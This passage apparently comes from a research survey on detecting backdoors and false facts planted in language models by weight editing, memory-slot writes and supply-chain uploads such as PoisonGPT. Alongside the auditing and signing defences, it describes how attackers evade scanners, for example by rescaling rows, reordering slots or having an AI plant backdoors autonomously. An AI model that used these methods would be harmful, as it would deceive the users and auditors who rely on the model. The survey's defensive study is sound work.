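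Memorisation is an even weaker clue to a backdoor planted by editing. BadEdit computes its weight change directly from a few texts, so the model is never trained to reproduce them. The model would probably not produce the trigger unprompted, though nobody appears to have run this scanner on a BadEdit or MEGen backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* presents a scanner that works without generating text. It computes a statistic from the weights and ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. The top-ranked token was correct for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. When an attacker trained the backdoored model with a penalty against the statistic, the scanner's overall first choice was wrong. In all eight such models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places in the weights that the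 scanner examined, but the scanner had no rule for choosing which place to trust. These backdoors came from fine-tuning, and the method needs a clean reference.

The closest test to editing is *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026), which planted backdoors by changing a small number of weights directly. One backdoor altered roughly 5,600 of the 2.78 billion parameters in Phi-2, a Microsoft model, or about 0.0002%. On eight reference prompts, the altered model's most likely next token always matched the original's. A comparison with the original exposed the change as a large outlier, but a separate check of the matrices' largest components flagged only one of the two altered matrices.

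Tanveer's scanner can also run without a clean copy. It looks for candidate trigger tokens, measures the model's internal response to them and checks the resulting text for a planted output. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. A "backdoored" label is therefore good evidence of a backdoor, but a "suspicious" label doesn't distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, so an operator could not use the scanner to clear a model for use. Tanveer calls these 22 models a development set, so the scanner may perform worse on new models.

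A defender can also watch for a backdoor taking effect instead of looking for its trigger in advance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity have detected this almost perfectly in test models, even when the classifiers' training examples did not contain the trigger. Those backdoors also came from training.

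### What a write to one slot leaves behind

Changing a single row of a memory table is also a rank-one update u vᵀ, where u has one nonzero entry and v is the change to that row. But neither of the traces that expose ROME would be visible. The other rows don't change, so they don't become more alike, and the changed row is too small a part of the table to produce one of its largest pieces.

The attack on the small Engram model changed five of the 8,191 rows in one table, where each row holds 32 numbers. The changed rows are involved in only 0.12% of all pairs of rows. To estimate the effect on the largest pieces, suppose that all rows have the same length ℓ and point in random directions. The squares of the 32 sizes σ then average about 256ℓ², and five new rows of that length can add at most 5ℓ², or 2%, to any one of them, even if they all point the same way. Chance alone would put the largest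 of the 32 squares about 13% above the average. The increase would be even harder to notice in real tables, which are less regular, and in bigger ones.

An attacker who writes unusually long rows would be easier to catch, because a defender can list the lengths of all the rows. But the attacker could avoid this by rescaling the rows, as Yang and colleagues did with their word-embedding row. If the defender has a clean copy of the model to compare against, however, a short list of changed rows is a more precise trace of the edit than a low-rank change.

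A change to the fusion parameters, by contrast, affects ordinary matrices, so a defender could apply the same tests to them as to a feed-forward layer. None of the studies above tried this. Fogel and colleagues trained these parameters without limiting the rank of the change, so there is no particular reason to expect a few dominant pieces. The tests don't apply to a GRACE codebook, which leaves the model's matrices unchanged.

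## What legitimate slot updates show about auditing slots

No published experiment appears to have measured how well an auditor finds malicious writes to memory slots. Fogel and colleagues made such writes but did not test whether anyone could find them. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who write to slots to teach a model new facts, a method an attacker could also use to plant false ones. Their experiments show how many slots an update changes, which ones, and how little of the change an ordinary test would detect.

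### How sparse memory finetuning chooses its slots

Lin and colleagues published sparse memory finetuning in October 2025. They took a 22-layer model design with 1.3 billion parameters and replaced the feed-forward part of layer 12 with a memory layer of one million slots. When they trained every slot that a new text read, the model forgot much of what it knew, probably because some of those slots do general work such as helping with grammar. Their method therefore trains only the slots that the new text reads often and ordinary text reads rarely:

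1. Before any update, the developer runs 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text through the model and records which slots each batch reads. These counts stay fixed afterwards, and the developer can store them with the model.
2. To teach a fact, the developer writes it as a statement and fills a batch with paraphrases of it.
3. The model processes the batch, and the program counts how often it reads each slot.
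4. Each slot gets a score from the two sets of counts.
5. One training step changes the values in the 500 slots with the highest scores. The keys, the other slots and the backbone stay frozen.

The score is TF-IDF, a measure that search engines use to find the words that are typical of a document:

score(i) = (cᵢ / C) · log( (B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1) )

Here cᵢ is the number of times the new batch reads slot i, C is the batch's total number of reads, B is the number of background batches, and bᵢ is the number of background batches that read slot i at least once. With invented counts, a batch that makes 500,000 reads might give these scores (using natural logarithms):

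| Slot | Reads by the new text | Background batches that read it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.0004 |
| B | 400 | 4 of 1,000 | 0.0042 |
| C | 5,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 |

Slot B wins although the new text reads it least. Slot C scores zero because every background batch reads it too.

### Forgetting, and how many slots a fact needs

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and then tested it on NaturalQuestions. Its score fell by 11% with sparse memory finetuning, 71% with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, and 89% when they fine-tuned all the weights. Part of the gap arose because they chose the best optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, for each method. With the same optimiser for all three, sparse memory finetuning still caused less forgetting, but its advantage was smaller.

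If the 11% loss were spread evenly over the 1,000 facts, each fact would lower the score by about 0.01%, which is too little for an auditor to detect one planted fact from a benchmark result.

To find out how many slots one fact occupies, Lin and colleagues counted the slots that the question and all the paraphrases had in common, typically 100 to 500. The model needed even fewer to learn the answer. In the three examples they describe in detail, training 25 slots was enough for two of the facts and 100 for the third. These facts were all true, but the score depends only on how often texts read a slot, so it would select slots for a false statement in the same way. A planted falsehood might therefore occupy 25 slots out of a million.

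However, the changes add up quickly. At 500 slots per step, 1,000 steps could change up to half of the table. In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,824 passages from Wikipedia and allowed each step to change 10,000 slots. That makes about 18 million slot changes in a table of one million. Many of these changes must have been to slots that had already changed, and Lin and colleagues do not report how many different slots had changed by the end.

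### Other ways to score slots

Two follow-up studies by the same four researchers tried a different score. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, proposed one based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. In the version they later settled on, a slot's score is

score(i) = p(i) · log( p(i) / q(i) )

where p(i) is the slot's share of all reads in the new batch and q(i) is its share in ordinary text. This can select very different slots. Suppose slot C above has 1% of the new batch's reads and 0.1% of the reads in ordinary text. Its KL score is 0.023, about five times that of slot B if B has 0.0002% of ordinary reads. TF-IDF would never choose slot C, because every background batch reads it.

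Which score worked better depended on the data. When Goyal and colleagues taught a small Qwen model trivia facts, TF-IDF preserved more of its other knowledge, while KL was more stable on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions.

Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, then ran a more careful comparison on the same model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They added a memory layer beside the feed-forward part of each of three layers and trained the model on 60,000 medical exam questions. In some runs they also trained a scaling factor for each memory layer, which controls how much of that layer's output enters the model.

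| Method | Medical exam | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Slots only, KL | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Slots only, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
| Slots and scaling factors, KL | 37.8% | 13.1 | 22.3% |
| Slots and scaling factors, TF-IDF | 36.9% | 13.5 | 24.5% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

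The exam has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. No method scored far above that. The gains from slot training were also small, and TF-IDF without the scaling factors hardly improved the score. But with KL, writing only to slots raised the score by 2.5 points with almost no forgetting. The scaling factors are fusion parameters, and an operator who froze them to make tampering easier to spot would have given up 0.9 points on the exam.

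Each training step in this experiment changed 512 of the 16,384 slots in each memory layer, about 3%. But the run had 11,250 steps, so the program chose each slot about 350 times on average. Gupta and colleagues state that all 44 million numbers in the value tables may change over a run. An auditor who compared the model before and after training could find that nearly every slot had changed, with the effects of hundreds of updates combined in each.

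Gupta and colleagues suggest that KL repeatedly selects the same heavily used slots, while TF-IDF selects a wider range. If so, an auditor would have fewer changed slots to check with KL, but each would be harder to interpret because it would combine more updates.

### What rarely read slots mean for a search

The TF-IDF rule steers new knowledge into slots that the model rarely reads on ordinary text or ordinary tests. For example, only 4 of the 1,000 background batches read slot B, so a test as long as 100 such batches would have about a 33% chance of reading it at all. Even then, one read would probably not reveal a planted fact, since a fact seems to need at least a couple of dozen slots. Stealth edits are hard to detect for a similar reason, because few test prompts land near the trigger.

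*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites an earlier observation that poisoning may be hidden in models with spare capacity well enough to defeat any analysis of the weights. A table with a million slots, many of them seldom used, has plenty of spare capacity.

However, if a tester asks about the right subject, the model will read the changed slots, because the training text about that subject determined which slots changed.

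An auditor who has a clean copy can also list the changed slots and use the background counts to check how often ordinary text reads each one. If the operator never updated the table, a changed slot that is rarely read would be a natural suspect. But if the operator uses sparse memory finetuning, honest updates also go to rarely read slots, so the auditor cannot use the counts to distinguish them from the edits of an attacker who follows the same rule.

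Legitimate updates are more useful for detecting writes that break the slot-selection rule. Under TF-IDF, an honest update would almost never change a slot that every background batch reads, so a change there would need an explanation. Someone who wanted to shift the model's tone on every topic would probably have to change such slots. The check would not work with KL, which can select slots like C for honest updates.

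An operator who keeps the training texts could check more precisely. In Lin and colleagues' model, the layers below the memory layer and all the keys stay frozen, so the model reads the same slots for a given text before and after an update. The operator could run each logged text through the original model, recompute the scores and get the exact list of slots each update was supposed to change. Any other changed slot would come from an unlogged write. This check would not catch a false statement an attacker slipped into the training texts, since its slots would be on the list. It would also work less well in Gupta and colleagues' model, where a change to the first memory layer can alter which slots the model reads in the next two.

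### The case that countable edits are easier to catch

Several research groups have argued that edits are easier to find or remove when they are stored separately from the model's original weights. Qiu and colleagues avoided added parameters in MEGen partly for this reason, and *Has this Fact been Edited?* left out modules that a user can easily remove. Hartvigsen and colleagues make the most direct claim, that users can inspect GRACE's codebook to see which predictions come from each value, while edits to a model's weights are hard to trace. Tanveer makes a similar point about adapters, which are added weights that come in a separate file. This separation can make adapters easier to inspect and remove, although they still need their own security check.

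None of them tested this claim in an experiment, and it combines three different advantages: the added parts are visible, removable, and readable.

A codebook attached to a model that normally has none is suspicious by itself. An auditor learns nothing from finding a memory module in a model such as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, because the model comes with one.

Whether a memory module can be removed cleanly depends on how it is built into the model. Gupta and colleagues froze all the original Qwen weights and added the memory's output to them, so switching off the memory would restore the original model exactly but also remove the honest updates. Goyal and colleagues instead replaced the feed-forward parts of three layers with memory layers and discarded the original weights. This immediately made the model worse, and it recovered only after they trained the new layers on general text. Removing those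 layers later would leave the model without three of its feed-forward parts, so the argument for excluding memory modules from detection experiments doesn't apply to them.

Reading the entries is more promising, but the list can be very long. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) describes a codebook in which each entry contains a key, a value and the text of the intended answer. After 50,000 edits, Llama 3.1 8B gave the new answers, gave them to reworded questions and left unrelated answers unchanged at least 89% of the time on each measure. At one minute per entry, a person would need about 830 hours to review all 50,000.

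The stored answers would make this review faster, but an auditor shouldn't trust them. When a question matches an entry, the model uses only the value. The stored answer is used to decide whether a later edit should update the same entry. An attacker could therefore label an entry "Seattle" and give it a value that makes the model output "Paris". The auditor has to switch an entry on and read the output to find out what it does.

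How widely an entry applies also affects how easily testers can find it by asking questions. With 1,000 edits, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 2% of reworded questions under GRACE and 84% under HoReN. Fang and colleagues count the higher rate as an improvement, and it is one for honest corrections, but it also means that people asking in their own words would uncover a planted falsehood more often.

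### Reviewing a million slots

An invented example shows how much a clean copy helps. An operator has a memory layer with one million slots and adds new facts in small updates that each change 300 slots. After 50 updates, 12,000 different slots have changed rather than 15,000, because some updates changed the same slots. An attacker planted one of the updates. A reviewer needs one minute per slot to look at the texts that make the model read that slot and judge what the slot does.

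| What the reviewer has | Slots to review | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A clean copy from just before the planted update | 300 | 5 hours |
| A clean copy from before all 50 updates | 12,000 | 200 hours |
| No copy, but read counts that rule out 80% of the slots | 200,000 | 3,300 hours |
| No copy and no read counts | 1,000,000 | 16,700 hours |

The last row amounts to about eight years of full-time work. A reviewer without an earlier copy could check a random sample instead, but 300 random slots would have only a 9% chance of including any of the planted ones. With a copy from just before the planted update, the reviewer could check all the planted slots in the same five hours.

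An automatic test would reduce the work but would have the same base-rate problem as answer classifiers. If it recognised 90% of the planted slots and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would find 270 planted slots whether it checked only the 12,000 changed slots or the full table. It would also raise 585 false alarms on the changed slots and almost 50,000 on the full table.

Reviewing whole updates would be far more efficient than reviewing slots one by one, because the reviewer would have 50 updates to examine instead of 12,000 slots and could start with the training text of each update. To allow this, the operator could save the old values of the 300 slots before each update. With 1,024 numbers per slot at two bytes each, this takes about 0.6 megabytes, compared with two gigabytes for a copy of the full table. Keeping such a history for edits to ordinary weights would take more space,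 since an editor such as MEMIT can change every number in several large matrices. The operator could store the low-rank change instead.

In the example, the reviewer must be able to tell what a slot does from the texts in which the model reads it. This may work for planted facts, since Lin and colleagues found that the model often reads a fact's slots at the ends of names. For a backdoor, it works only if the trigger appears in the texts the reviewer runs through the model. A slot that responds to a made-up phrase would have no examples that reveal what it does. The comparison also has to cover the fusion parameters, because BadEngram's fusion-only attack changes no rows.

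### Why a changed slot isn't necessarily a malicious one

Comparing a model with a clean copy gives an exact list of changes. Fogel and colleagues compared every number in their small Engram model before and after the attack, and in all three runs every changed row was among the 72 that the attack was allowed to change. They were checking that the attack stayed within its limits, but an auditor with both versions would get the same list.

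A list of changed slots doesn't show whether each change was honest or malicious. Suppose a slot's value has two coordinates, the first pushing the model towards "Seattle" and the second towards "Paris". When a museum moves from Seattle to Paris, an honest update changes the value of one of its slots from (2, 0) to (0, 2). An attacker makes the same change to a slot for the Space Needle. The difference is (−2, 2) in both cases. To tell them apart, the auditor has to find out which slot belongs to which building and know that the museum has moved and the Space Needle hasn't.

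Li and colleagues, who sorted edits by type, make the same distinction. They say that detecting an edit is trivial when the original weights are available, but that identifying the type of edit by comparing weights is difficult.

In ordinary fine-tuned models, comparing the weights before and after training can help reveal a backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters. They subtracted the original weights from the altered ones and translated the main directions of the difference into words. With their best method, a word that named the hidden behaviour was among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, such a word would be "whale". They scored the methods by looking for words they had chosen in advance. An auditor would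 not know which words to look for and would have to recognise the suspicious one in the list.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method, which looks for words that fine-tuning has taught a model to respond to, ranked the trigger as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. Words about refusing requests also seemed to reveal one of the backdoors until they turned up in its control. A difference in the weights can thus show what the training text was about, but the auditor still has to put a candidate trigger into a prompt to find out whether it does any harm.

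An auditor could try the same translation on the changed values in a memory table, though nobody appears to have done so. It might produce a list of planted answers, but in the example above both slots would yield "Paris".

Attackers can also interfere with the comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues hid backdoors from their own weight-based methods by reordering a layer's hidden units, which doesn't change the model's behaviour. An attacker could likewise reorder a memory layer's slots together with their keys, so that almost every row differed from the clean copy. This would be easier to deal with than reordered hidden units, because the auditor could match the slots by key instead of by position. The reordering would also be a warning in itself, since legitimate updates don't change the keys.

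### Working back from a wrong answer

The closest method to slot auditing with measured results works on a different kind of memory, the written notes that some AI agents store and search later. *MemAudit* (2026) starts after poisoned notes have made an agent behave harmfully. It estimates how much each note contributed to the behaviour, looks for notes that don't fit with the rest, and ranks notes for removal. Removing the top-ranked notes substantially reduced the attack's success on both question answering and longer tasks, and the method did not require advance information about which notes were poisoned.

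Notes are easier to audit than slots because a person can read them and each usually works on its own, while a fact in a memory layer is spread over dozens of slots. But starting from a known failure would suit memory layers well. If a user reported that the model had placed the Space Needle in Paris, the operator in the invented example could restore the table to its state after update 25 and ask again. If the answer was right, the planted update came later, and the operator could try update 37 next. Halving the range each time would identify the update in about six questions. The operator could then restore the 300 slots it changed, although this would also undo any later changes to those slots.

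This depends on somebody noticing the wrong answer and reporting it. Someone would probably report a falsehood about a famous building eventually, but nobody would report a backdoor that stops the model from refusing harmful requests, because only the attacker knows the trigger.

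## Tampering and integrity checks in distributed models

The best-known edited model to reach a public repository came from a company that wanted to prove the attack was possible.

### PoisonGPT

In 2023, Mithril Security used ROME to edit GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, describe how the company then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". They imagine a school that downloads it for a history chatbot and passes the falsehood on to its students.

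Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the group's page, so the false name fools only people who mistype or misread the real one. Huynh and Hardouin argue that the edit is harder to catch, because the edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence because ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of the moon landing, and a single question about it would have exposed the edit.

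Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reported more than 40 downloads. The model's page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it didn't mention the false fact. Daniel Huynh, the company's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the edit and that its use in a real product was unlikely.

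Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security had publicly admitted the edit, so the episode doesn't show whether anyone else would have found it. Mithril Security was also promoting AICert, a planned tool that would certify which data and code had produced a model. Hugging Face's head of communications agreed that provenance matters, but told Vice that the company's framing served its advertising.

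### No confirmed case

No source published up to late 2026 appears to confirm a malicious knowledge edit in a released or deployed model. The known examples come from researchers demonstrating an attack.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that such edits don't exist. Youssef and colleagues point out that a user who notices a false answer will probably blame the model's poor quality, since language models make mistakes anyway. Backdoors would draw even fewer complaints. A user who does suspect tampering would need to know what the model was made from, and often can't find out. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, of which 29.6% had a named base model and 7.1% had named training datasets. Without a known base model, an investigator has no clean copy to compare against.

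A lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has uploaded maliciously edited models. If, hypothetically, attackers had uploaded 100 edited models, and each had a 1% chance that somebody would recognise and report the edit, there would still be a 37% chance of no reports.

However, an edited model may also go unreported because hardly anyone uses it. Only 7.7% of the models in the same count had received a "like". An attacker who wants many victims has to make a model popular, imitate a trusted publisher or get into that publisher's files.

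### Cheap editors and unverified uploads

Youssef and colleagues argue that such attacks deserve attention before anyone confirms one, because editing is easy and model-sharing platforms don't check the edited models. Free software libraries let people with little programming experience apply several editing methods to many models. Once its editor network is trained, MEND edits ten facts in LLaMA-7B in less than seven seconds, while MEMIT takes almost 170 seconds. An attacker could fine-tune a model to summarise news better, add a few false facts and publish it with an accurate description of the improvement. Users would get the promised summaries, and nobody would check for other changes.

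They also answer three objections:

- **Editing damages the model.** Some single ROME edits make a model collapse, and long sequences of edits make it forget. Youssef and colleagues reply that later versions of ROME avoid the collapses. The damage from many edits also matters less to an attacker who needs only one.
- **Most people use commercial services such as ChatGPT, not downloaded models.** Journalists and organisations that handle private data often prefer models they can run themselves, and their readers may then encounter the falsehoods without knowing that a model was involved. An employee with access to a commercial model's weights could also edit it.
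- **Unedited models already produce bias and falsehoods.** Detection methods often look for systematic patterns, which a model with one targeted edit may not show.

The last answer is the strongest, because a targeted falsehood needs a different kind of search from a general bias.

Attacks have become cheaper. Earlier ones needed an expert to choose the layer and collect background text, but in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), a language model planted backdoors in three small models (0.8 to 3 billion parameters) from plain-text instructions. The whole job took 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card and cost $1.74. The backdoors had an attack success rate of 99.2% on the kind of text used to build them, and multiple-choice accuracy changed by only 0.07 percentage points. These results don't show that the method would work as well on much larger models.

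### What repository scans look for

Hugging Face scans every uploaded model. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), it was the only major model hub with built-in scanners. These scanners mainly look for files that could harm the user's computer. For example, a file in Python's pickle format can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads it.

Protect AI, a security company whose scans appear on Hugging Face, sorts the threats it finds into three groups (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*). Deserialisation threats are malicious instructions that run when a model file loads. Runtime threats are unsafe operations that run when someone uses the model. The third group, "backdoor", covers hidden changes to the model's architecture (the operations it performs), but not changes to its learned weights.

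A ROME edit changes the values of some of a model's weights. It adds no instructions or operations, and the file keeps the same format and size. A scanner that looks for dangerous code therefore has no basis for distinguishing the Gagarin model from the original GPT-J.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) tested Hugging Face's scans with a backdoor in a chat template, the text in a model file that arranges a conversation before the model reads it. The researchers uploaded several such models and later removed them. The scan did not flag a backdoored version of Microsoft's Phi-4, although its template was readable text. Weights are even harder to interpret, so a clean scan is no evidence against a knowledge edit.

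Users don't always act on scanner warnings. Nguyen and colleagues started with 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged and found 3,757 of them in the code of at least one public project. In a closer study of 1,156 Python files, they found no recurring pattern of developers verifying where a model came from. A flag means that a file could be dangerous and doesn't prove that its publisher meant harm, so these figures aren't counts of attacks. They suggest that a new kind of check would help only if the software applied it by default.

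### How a signed manifest works

A signed manifest can use cryptographic hashes to show that a file has changed, without anyone needing to understand the change. Unlike Engram's hash functions, which let different phrases share a row, a cryptographic hash turns a whole file into a short code that in practice no other file shares. Changing one weight produces a completely different code.

Fogel and colleagues built a verifier of this kind against their BadEngram attack, which hides a backdoor in a model's memory module. It works as follows:

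1. The publisher computes a hash for every file of an approved version of the model, including any memory file distributed separately.
2. The publisher lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with a private key.
3. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature with the publisher's public key. This shows that the holder of the private key approved the list and that nobody has altered it since.
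4. The software recomputes the hash of each file it has received and compares it with the list.
5. It refuses to load the model if a file is missing, added or different.

With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, a check after a fusion-only attack might look like this:

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the received file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | a41f | a41f | Match |
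| Fusion parameters | 77c0 | e95b | Changed |
| Memory table | 3d08 | 3d08 | Match |
| Extra codebook | Not listed | 5b62 | Added |

This model would have passed a check of only the backbone and the memory table. The last row shows how the same method would detect an edit stored in an added codebook, even if every original file were unchanged.

In the test on the full Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the verifier accepted the clean version and rejected the one with altered fusion parameters, and it identified the changed blocks of weights. Any correct implementation should pass this test, because the method compares bytes and doesn't depend on how the model behaves. This also means that a backdoor with a rare trigger is no harder to detect.

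The verifier can't catch a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it, because the hashes would still match. Fogel and colleagues list two other gaps: an attacker could take over the signing system, or the model could be changed after the check, while it is running.

A signature also identifies only the key that made it. Mithril Security could have signed its Gagarin model in its own name, and the check would have succeeded for anyone who accepted that key but failed for anyone who required EleutherAI's. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore tells users to decide which publishers they trust before they check the signature.

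### Model signing in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its software for signing models (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). In June it published a standard format, in which one signature covers a list of hashes for all the model's files, including its settings and tokenizer (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

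NVIDIA's NGC catalogue was the first large hub to adopt the system. NVIDIA has signed every version of its own models there since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF also worked with Kaggle, Google's hub, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload.

In June 2026, Hugging Face began letting publishers upload from automated build systems without storing a secret access key there (Hugging Face, *Changelog*, 2026). This gives attackers one fewer key to steal. It controls who can upload, but users who download a copy of the model from elsewhere still need a signature to check the files.

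Most of this work covers only the simplest of the three levels that CoSAI describes, which proves that the files are the ones the publisher signed. At the next level, signatures link a model to the models it came from. At the highest, signed records also describe how the publisher made the model, and organisations use them to decide automatically what may run. Youssef and colleagues want something close to this: proof that a published model results only from the training its publisher describes. Huynh and Hardouin explain that one can't check this by repeating the training, because random variation in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to get the same weights, and retraining is often too expensive.

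### Compressed copies

Many people download a quantised copy of a model instead of the files that the original developer signed. The copy stores each weight in about four bits instead of 16, and somebody other than the developer often makes it. Its hashes differ from the original's, so the developer's signature can't verify it. Fogel and colleagues' attack on Qwen altered a file in GGUF, the format that many of these copies use.

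The person who makes the quantised copy could sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the signature would only show who made the copy. Someone who added a backdoor during quantisation could also produce a valid signature. To check that the copy matches the signed original, a user would have to repeat the quantisation and get exactly the same file.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found none that recorded everything needed to do this. In every case, the missing information was the software environment used to make the copy. Quantisation searches for the scale that best fits each block of weights, and small rounding differences between computers can change the result.

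The copies can often be reproduced in principle. For four repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied two details missing from the model pages: a compiler setting that affects rounding and the exact recipe for each block of weights. With these, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%.

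They also tried to detect tampering without exact reproduction, by checking whether a copy differed from the expected file by more than normal rounding would explain. This test could miss small changes spread evenly over up to about 0.2% of the weights, and it missed a targeted change to the embedding table. Yang and colleagues showed that one row of such a table can hold a backdoor, so a statistical test is a poor substitute for an exact match.

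### Memory tables in separate files

If a developer distributes Engram's tables separately, a signature on the backbone doesn't protect against a replaced table. The check has to cover both files and confirm that they belong together, because a genuine table from an older version would still have a valid signature. Fogel and colleagues' manifest therefore lists the backbone version that each separate table belongs to. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the memory module shares files with the rest of the model, so checking every file covers it.

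Separate tables may also have weaker protection. Fogel and colleagues describe organisations that guard the backbone closely but keep memory files in cloud storage that many programs can write to. They also describe automated systems that refresh the tables with new knowledge, where an attacker's write would look routine. They present this as common practice, but they say such memory modules reached large open-weight models only in August 2026, so their account is better read as a forecast.

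Checking the table when it is loaded is not enough if it stays in ordinary computer memory while the model runs, because somebody with access to that memory could change rows after the check. Fogel and colleagues mention this attack but did not test it.

### Signatures for a model that keeps changing

A signature covers one exact state of a model's files. If an operator writes new facts into the model's memory slots, the first legitimate update makes the signature check fail, just as an attack would. If the operator then turns off the check for the memory table, the part of the model that changes most often loses that protection.

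CoSAI says that producers must sign each modified version. After 50 updates, an operator would have 51 signed manifests, and each should refer to the one before. The operator could also sign a record of each update, with its date, the training text and the slots it changed. An attacker could not then rewrite an old record without invalidating its signature, which protects the history a reviewer needs to compare slots with an earlier clean copy.

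Hashing each slot separately works well for a memory layer. With one million slots, the hashes would take 32 megabytes, compared with about two gigabytes for a copy of the table in the earlier example. Comparing two signed lists of hashes would show exactly which slots had changed, but restoring them would require saved values. A ROME edit changes almost every row of an ordinary matrix, so a list of row hashes would be much less useful there.

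The new signatures are only as reliable as the process that issues them. A program that signs every update automatically would also sign one that plants a false fact. A person could approve each update instead, but would have to judge whether its content is true. Operators could expose unlogged writes by recomputing each update from its logged training text, but only if the computation gives the same result each time. Liu and Tsai's results suggest that this would require fixing the software settings in advance.

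A GRACE codebook can gain entries while the model is in service. A check before loading would miss these entries until the next restart, so the operator would have to verify each correction before adding it to the codebook.
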